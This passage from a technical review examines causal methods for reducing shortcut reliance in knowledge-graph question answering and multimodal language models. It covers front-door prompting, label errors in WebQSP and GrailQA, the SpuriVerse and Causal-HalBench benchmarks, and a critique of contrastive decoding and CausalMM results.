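Front-door prompting applies front-door adjustment to a language model's written reasoning. The question is the cause, the reasoning is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome. In outline, a developer asks the model for several lines of reasoning, groups the similar ones, and uses the size of each group as an estimate of P(reasoning | question). To approximate the average over other questions, the developer asks the model for an answer based on each line of reasoning, using prompts with different worked examples. The final answer is the one with the highest weighted average.

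Suppose that seven of ten lines of reasoning about David Luiz use his nationality and three use his team, so the formula gives these groups weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A line of reasoning that concludes "he is Brazilian, so the answer is Brazil" will lead to the answer "Brazil" almost regardless of which examples surround it. The adjustment therefore leaves the shortcut in place, because the weights already reflect the model's preference for nationality. The adjustment might help more if the model reasoned correctly but then gave a common answer that didn't follow from its reasoning.

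The front-door conditions are also doubtful here. If the model has memorized the answer and generates a suitable explanation for it, the question affects the answer directly, not only through the reasoning. Associations from the model's training can influence both the reasoning and the answer, and conditioning on the question doesn't block that influence. Positivity is a smaller problem than in CATT, since the same question can lead to several lines of reasoning, but reasoning about David Luiz's team will never occur with a question about Demeter's siblings. As with causal attention, front-door prompting has to be justified by experiments. A good control would take an ordinary majority vote over the ten answers, using the same number of model calls.

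### Errors in the benchmark answers

Small differences between these systems are hard to interpret because many of the benchmark answers are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand. They judged as correct 52% of the sampled items in WebQSP, 49.33% in CWQ and 30% in GrailQA.

Some labelled answers in WebQSP are wrong or out of date. The dataset gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" and names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Other questions have several right answers, only some of which are labelled, or are too vague to answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living. The usual scoring method adds further errors because it requires an exact match. For "What is the Australian dollar called?",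 it marks "Australian dollar" wrong because the labelled answer is "AUD".

The audit's percentages are uncertain. With 100 sampled questions, the true correctness rate for WebQSP could plausibly be between 42% and 62%, and with 60 questions, the rate for GrailQA could be between 18% and 42%. The paper also reports a correctness rate for MetaQA, another of the datasets, as 20% in one place and 25% in another. But even at 62%, more than a third of the WebQSP questions would be faulty.

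*STAR* scores 88.7% on a benchmark where only about half the items are sound. If the audit's sample is representative, *STAR* must be marked correct on at least 37% of the test questions despite a fault in the question or label. This can happen because a system that follows Freebase will reproduce its outdated facts, which the benchmark counts as correct, while the name of Peru's current president would be marked wrong. Naming any one of the listed answers is also enough to score.

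Random labeling faults would mostly hide real differences between systems. If noise replaced half the labels, a true improvement of two points would appear as about one. But faults that follow a pattern can also create differences. A retriever that learned how the annotators usually interpreted vague questions would gain points without reasoning any better. A lead of ten questions on WebQSP is too small to rule this out, and it is also within the sampling error of about 0.8 points for a single score. The 8.3-point fall in CWQ errors with very similar wording is much harder to explain this way.

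Wrong answers can also harm training. If the training set gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, a search for good examples will look for a path from Murray to 2005, and any path it finds will count as correct reasoning for a "where" question. Rules that favour rare paths could make this worse, because a path to a wrong answer is likely to be unusual.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions based on Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers maintain. A language model explores part of the graph until it has enough facts for a question that needs several steps. It then writes the question, the answer, a database query and the smallest set of facts that supports the answer. A program runs the query and accepts the question if the result matches the answer. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found that 96%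 were correct. Because each question comes with its supporting facts, a developer can also test whether a retriever found the right path. But the questions all come from the same kind of procedure, so they may share regularities that a model could learn.

### Testing the path as well as the answer

GrailQA divides its questions into three levels of generalisation. The i.i.d. level is an in-distribution test, with relations and combinations of relations that appear in training. At the compositional level, the relations are familiar but their combination is new. For example, the training set might include questions about which team a player belongs to and which country a company is based in, while a test question asks which country a player's team is based in. At the zero-shot level, the question requires a relation that never appears in training.

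The three levels help to distinguish shortcuts. A retriever that has memorised common paths can do well at the first level but should do badly at the second, compositional level. At the third, zero-shot level, the retriever has no training examples of the relation, so the wording is one of the few cues it can use. A correction that made it ignore similar wording might therefore help at the compositional level and hurt at the zero-shot level. *STAR* reports an overall GrailQA score, based on 1,000 questions, which can't show these separate effects. Given the audit's result for GrailQA, a developer should check the labels before comparing the three scores.

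Editing the graph is a more direct test. For David Luiz, a developer could make two copies of the graph, one that places his team in a different country and one that changes his nationality. If the system uses the intended path, its answer should change only with the first edit. If the answer follows the nationality instead, the system is using the shortcut. If neither edit changes the answer, the language model may be answering from memory. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same principle when they removed relevant and irrelevant objects from photographs, but editing a triple leaves no visual traces that could affect the result.

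The edits should be consistent, since a system might detect a contradiction if a team moves to another country but its stadium does not. The prompt should also state that the graph describes an imaginary world, so that the model is less likely to correct the altered facts. Replacing the names with invented ones would further reduce the influence of memory and test whether a system can follow a path between entities it has never encountered.

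The simplest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to remove the knowledge graph. In the comparison in *STAR*, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 75.2% of the WebQSP questions correctly without it. GPT-4o, also without a graph, answered 90.39% correctly on FreeBaseQA, the dataset with the fewest errors in the audit. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the retriever works, and newer language models probably remember even more of the answers.

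Memory can also affect comparisons between complete systems. When the same *STAR* retriever supplied its best path to each language model, Llama 3.3 had an F1 score of 75.3% on WebQSP and DeepSeek-R1-70B had 86.3%. The 11-point difference must come from the language model, through better reading, better memory or both. On CWQ, the difference was only 0.3 points. A developer testing a causal filter should therefore keep the language model fixed and report separate results for questions the model can't answer without the graph.

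## Shortcuts and causal corrections in multimodal language models

Most of the VQA models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers and learn from one dataset. A multimodal language model is a large language model that also takes images as input. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

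Large-scale pretraining could weaken shortcuts, because a bigger and more varied collection of images contains more exceptions to any one pattern. But the language model brings in associations from its text training, which could strengthen the language prior.

### Collecting real errors

The SpuriVerse benchmark starts from mistakes made by GPT-4o. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain and to name the likely cue in each. Human annotators accepted 194 of them. A typical cue is an umbrella, which can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visible.

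To check each cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points higher without the cue. That gap is only three images out of ten, so a question can easily pass by chance. If a cue had no effect and each model had a 50% chance of getting any image right, about a third of the questions would still pass.

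The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

| | Real images with a cue | Generated images with a cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.90 | 42.42 | 77.58 |
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
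| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16 | 34.60 | 80.56 |
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |
| Guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the real images. GPT-4o's score means little because the questions are ones it had answered wrongly. The other models' scores are more informative. If the questions were merely hard, these models should score around chance, so their lower scores suggest that many models choose the same wrong options. Yang and colleagues also attribute the gap between the first and last columns to the cues, but those columns contain different questions. The generated images without the cue would make a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include them.

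The models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from the scores how current models would do. But the scores do show that pretraining on very large collections had not removed the problem by then.

### Warnings and fine-tuning

On the real images, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 25.0%, left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unchanged at 37.9% and lowered Llama-3.2-11B's from 35.5% to 33.1%. Another prompt, which warned the model about spurious features and told it to describe them before answering, raised accuracy to 41.9% for GPT-4o, 51.6% for Qwen and 50.0% for Llama. It changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points.

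The researchers conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution. Still, adding one instruction raised Qwen's and Llama's scores by about 14 points, a large gain for such a small change. GPT-4o's larger gain is less impressive because the questions were selected for its errors, and almost any change of prompt would help on such questions.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers split the data by type of correlation, so the models never trained on the cues that appeared in the test.

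| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.20 | 81.20 | 41.60 | 73.44 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.40 | 79.84 | 48.80 | 71.20 |
| Real images with cues | 45.60 | 81.36 | 59.20 | 66.48 |
| Generated images with cues | 78.40 | 67.20 | 80.00 | 56.80 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.80 | 74.48 | 71.20 | 64.72 |

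Training on some correlations helps with others, and the row for ordinary questions shows that extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues think the models learned to ignore distracting cues in general. But in every training image with a cue, the cue suggests a wrong answer, so a model could also learn to reject the most obvious option. That would explain why both models lost at least 14 points on ordinary questions, and it resembles the inverted guessing that does well on VQA-CP. Adding images in which the cue suggests the right answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help show which explanation is right.

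### Replacing an object in the photograph

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, test a narrower shortcut, in which a model reports an object because it usually appears with another one. They replaced one object in each of 757 photographs with something that rarely occurs in such a scene. A bear might replace a person on skis. An image generator repainted the area, and they discarded poor results by hand, leaving 1,387 edited images.

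The models answer questions of the form "Is there an object of this kind in the image?" Some ask about an object that stays in the picture, such as the skis. Others ask about absent objects that often accompany the one replaced. Two measures of reliance on co-occurrence follow:

contextual change = accuracy on the remaining object before the edit − accuracy after it

absent-object change = accuracy on absent objects after the edit − accuracy before it

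The first measure is positive if a model recognises skis partly by the skier. The second is positive if seeing a person makes the model report a backpack that isn't there, since removing the person should then correct the error. The table gives both measures in percentage points for nine models from 2024 and early 2025. The last column is the percentage of cases in which the model missed the inserted object.

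| | Contextual change | Absent-object change | Inserted object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

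Most of the changes are small, and some may be caused by the image editing itself. Repainting the skier can also damage the skis, a risk that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They checked that the inserted objects are recognisable, but a better control would be to repaint the person as a different person and measure the same changes.

They also suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-VL missed far more inserted objects than the older LLaVA-NeXT, but the table gives little support for this suggestion.

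Qwen2.5-VL has the smallest contextual change of the nine. Even in the unedited photographs, it recognised only 70.0% of the contextual objects and correctly rejected 97.6% of the absent ones, so it seems to tend to answer "no" in general.

The benchmark's causal graph treats co-occurrence as a confounder and the edit as an intervention that removes it. But a trained network receives only the image and the question, so the tester sets its entire input in every test. The contextual change measures how much one object influences the answer about another. This is useful to know whether or not it is called confounding, and Agarwal and colleagues measured something similar by erasing objects.

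### Questions that don't need the image

A high score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a model uses the image, because many questions can be answered without it. *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The wording of a question may make only one option plausible, or general knowledge may be enough to answer it.

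Answering a visual question without the image is not always a harmful shortcut. *KMMMU* (2026) examined 60 Korean exam questions that GPT-5 mini had answered correctly without the image. In some, the text contained nearly all the necessary facts, so the picture was only an illustration. In others, the model could eliminate options or rely on what is usually true in the subject.

Benchmarks with several images per question also allow shortcuts. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit that used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, covered 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks, most of them built for questions about several images. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions can have even stronger cues. In *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a simple classifier using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal features perfectly separated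 answerable from unanswerable questions in one set by their text alone. In another set, it separated them perfectly by the image alone, because the set's creators had masked parts of some images and left visible traces.

More carefully designed benchmarks are harder to answer without the images or sound. When *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) removed the images from its own benchmark, six open models lost 34 to 61 points, though it did not run this test on proprietary models. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models scored 9 to 23 points above guessing without images or sound, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points under normal conditions.

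*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, the strongest recent model tested this way, 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times, so most of the passes were lucky guesses. One task asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model named a flash flood and described "torn-away banks with exposed roots" that it could not have seen. A detailed visual explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

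A developer can check a benchmark with the four conditions in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026): image and question, image only, question only, and answer options only. Like the question-only baseline for VQA, this check shows which shortcuts the benchmark allows but does not show whether a model uses them.

### Contrasting the answer with one for a distorted image

CF-VQA subtracts what a separately trained branch predicts from the question. Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to a multimodal language model without any training. It runs the same model twice, once normally and once with an input that should make it rely on its prior. For each possible next token, the new score is

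(1 + α) × score with the real input − α × score with the distorted input

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received little attention.

With α = 1, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the square of its normal probability divided by its probability with the distorted input. Suppose a model sees a green banana and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.55 and "green" 0.45. With a noisy image, it gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1. The contrast raises "green" to 0.86. If the banana is yellow but stands in greenish light, the normal probabilities might be 0.7 for "yellow" and 0.3 for "green". With the same noisy-image probabilities, the contrast gives "green" 0.62, so it can over-correct as CF-VQA does.

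Like CF-VQA, the method assumes that the prediction without a usable image is a good estimate of the question's direct effect. VCD and ICD run the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. SID needs less computation because it repeats only the later layers, with a shorter input.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) ran the controls that most papers on these methods lack. They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Half of the correct answers are "yes". With a noisy image, the model mostly answered "no", probably because the noise hid the object. Subtracting that prediction makes a final answer of "yes" more likely, whether or not the object is there.

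On POPE's random COCO questions, plain LLaVA answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, so VCD's push toward "yes" helped, raising accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, which ask about absent objects that seem likely, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced gains comparable to those of the contrastive methods. CF-VQA had shown the same weakness, since its results depended heavily on how it represented a missing input.

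Contrastive methods also gain from an accompanying rule that discards any token whose normal probability is below a fraction β of the highest one. For a question about a mobile phone, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would therefore choose "yes", the wrong answer, 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes". The model then behaves as in greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Yin and colleagues found that this rule alone accounts for nearly all the gains of contrastive methods over random sampling.

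*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the corrections that VCD, ICD and SID make inside the models. A useful correction would lower "yes" more when the object is absent. The size of VCD's correction distinguished wrong "yes" answers from right ones 52.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figures for ICD and SID were higher, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but SID on average raised "yes" even when it was the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the correction with random noise of similar size, caption scores stayed the same or improved.

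This is strong evidence against the claimed mechanism for reducing invented objects in the older models tested. A contrast might still reduce a different prior, such as the usual colour of a banana.

### Changing attention at inference

CausalMM, the method in Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, disturbs the model's attention instead of its input. It replaces the attention weights in the image encoder, the language model or both with, for example, random or equal values. The new score for a token is

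*s* + γ × [(*s* − *sᵥ*) + (*s* − *sₜ*)]

where *s* is the normal score, *sᵥ* the score with altered attention in the image encoder, and *sₜ* the score with altered attention in the language model. With only one of the two differences, this is the formula for contrastive decoding, with γ in place of α.

Zhou and colleagues justify CausalMM by back-door adjustment, with the model's visual and language priors as the confounder. The adjustment would average over different values of those priors, but they are in the model's weights. A trained model has only one set of weights, so there is nothing to average over, and CausalMM never calculates the average. It keeps the earlier work's comparison with a counterfactual output, as in CF-VQA. The combined version needs three sets of scores for each token, so it could take up to three times as much computation.

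CausalMM uses random sampling in all its experiments and reports no greedy-decoding baseline. Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 on the same POPE subsets partly make up for this. Accuracies are in percent.

| | COCO, random | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Zhou and colleagues | 83.53 | 75.16 |
| Sampling with VCD, Zhou and colleagues | 86.40 | 76.33 |
| Sampling with CausalMM, Zhou and colleagues | 88.93 | 79.53 |
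| Greedy, Yin and colleagues | 87.1 | 80.9 |

If the two setups are comparable, greedy decoding achieves about two thirds of CausalMM's gain on the first subset and beats it on the second, while running the model only once. Zhou and colleagues also report a gain of 143.7 points across six measures of VLind-Bench, which tests for language priors more directly than POPE. That result is more promising, but it also needs to be compared with greedy decoding and with random noise added to the scores.

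### Training with a confounder dictionary

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the model during training. They found that LLaVA's internal vectors for a dining table lie close to those for objects that often appear with one. This clustering is weak in the image encoder's output but strong after the projector, which suggests that the model learns it when training on image instructions.

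The method treats co-occurring objects as an observed confounder. It builds a dictionary with one entry per object class, each an average of that class's vectors. New attention layers in the projector and at the end of the language model add a weighted sum of the entries:

new output = original output + Σₘ *bₘ*(*x*) *dₘ*

Here *dₘ* is an entry after a learned transformation, and *bₘ*(*x*) is its attention weight for the input *x*. Back-door adjustment would weight each class by its overall frequency, but these weights depend on the input, as in ordinary conditioning. Hu and colleagues say they chose input-dependent weights to avoid adding the same vector for every input. CATT departs from its front-door formula for the same reason, and Causal-LLaVA also borrows CATT's approximation of moving the average inside the network.

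The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 30.3% to 28.2% for LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model, but only from 52.1% to 51.4% for the stronger LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. POPE scores rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points across all three models tested. The extra layers add little computation at inference because the model still runs only once.

The ablations vary the position of the new layers and how they share weights, but they don't test an ordinary attention module of the same size or a random dictionary. Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate when pretraining the first-generation versions. They reported no baseline trained with these settings, so the settings could explain some of the difference.

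*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* provides a partial comparison, using a smaller, task-specific network. On one shifted test, a dictionary of answers raised accuracy from 37.7% to 41.2%, while training with mismatched photographs instead raised it to 41.9%. On a second test, the dictionary raised accuracy by half a percentage point and the mismatched photographs did not help.

### Training on the context alone

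Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, work on detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with a picture. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often in sarcastic posts. The method tries to isolate such cues by masking the core meaning of the text and the most important regions of the picture. Like CF-VQA, it assumes that the prediction from what remains estimates an unwanted effect that one can subtract:

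corrected probability = *p*(text, picture) − α × *p*(picture context) − β × *p*(text context)

This takes three runs of the model. Another version adds the context-only inputs to the training data with a wrong label, so the model needs only one run at inference. The full system trains three specialised models, called experts, and a router that decides which to combine. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model.

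| | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Relative inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.74 | 69.79 | 1 |
| Subtraction | 87.68 | 71.46 | 3 |
| Training on context with wrong labels | 88.13 | 70.79 | 1 |
| Experts with router | 88.42 | 72.08 | 3 |

Training with the wrong labels may reinforce the spurious correlations it is meant to weaken. The researchers use a context only if it gives the correct answer a lower probability than the full post does. Suppose a sincere post mentions the weather, and this context alone suggests sarcasm. The wrong label for the context is then "sarcastic", so training reinforces the link between weather and sarcasm.

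The gains may therefore come from more varied training data, or from combining several models in the full system. Wu and colleagues tested the components separately, but they did not test context-only inputs with random labels or a combination of three ordinary models. They report that an ideal router would raise accuracy on sarcasm to 92.40%. That router chooses experts by comparing the probability the base model assigns to the correct answer when given the full post with the probabilities it assigns when given each context alone. A real router can't do this because it has no access to the correct answer.

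### Reasoning models and image tools

Step-by-step reasoning might help a model notice that an umbrella doesn't prove it is raining. On SpuriVerse, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored highest on generated images but did worse than guessing on real ones. The newer *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has 2,066 questions about causes and effects in videos. For each question, the model has to choose one of six answers and mark where and when the evidence appears.

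Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer for 50.3% of the questions, compared with 23.1% from the text alone and 91.9% for people. But for 42.3% of all questions, it was right without accurately locating any of the evidence. GPT-5 was right on 46.3% of the questions, including 32.9% of all questions where it didn't accurately locate any evidence. Zhang and colleagues call these answers spurious, which may be too harsh, because a model can use part of a video without being able to draw an accurate box around it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 39.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for the ordinary version.

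*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models rely more on the text they have already written than on the image. If so, a guess based on a question's wording could persist through later reasoning steps meant to check it against the image.

Tools that crop or enlarge an image could help when a small object is too unclear for the model to identify. They are less likely to help when the model has good evidence but gives it too little weight. The model also selects which part of the image to examine, so the learned association behind a wrong answer could lead it to select the wrong region. A developer could test this by running the same model on SpuriVerse with its tools, without them, and with randomly chosen crops.
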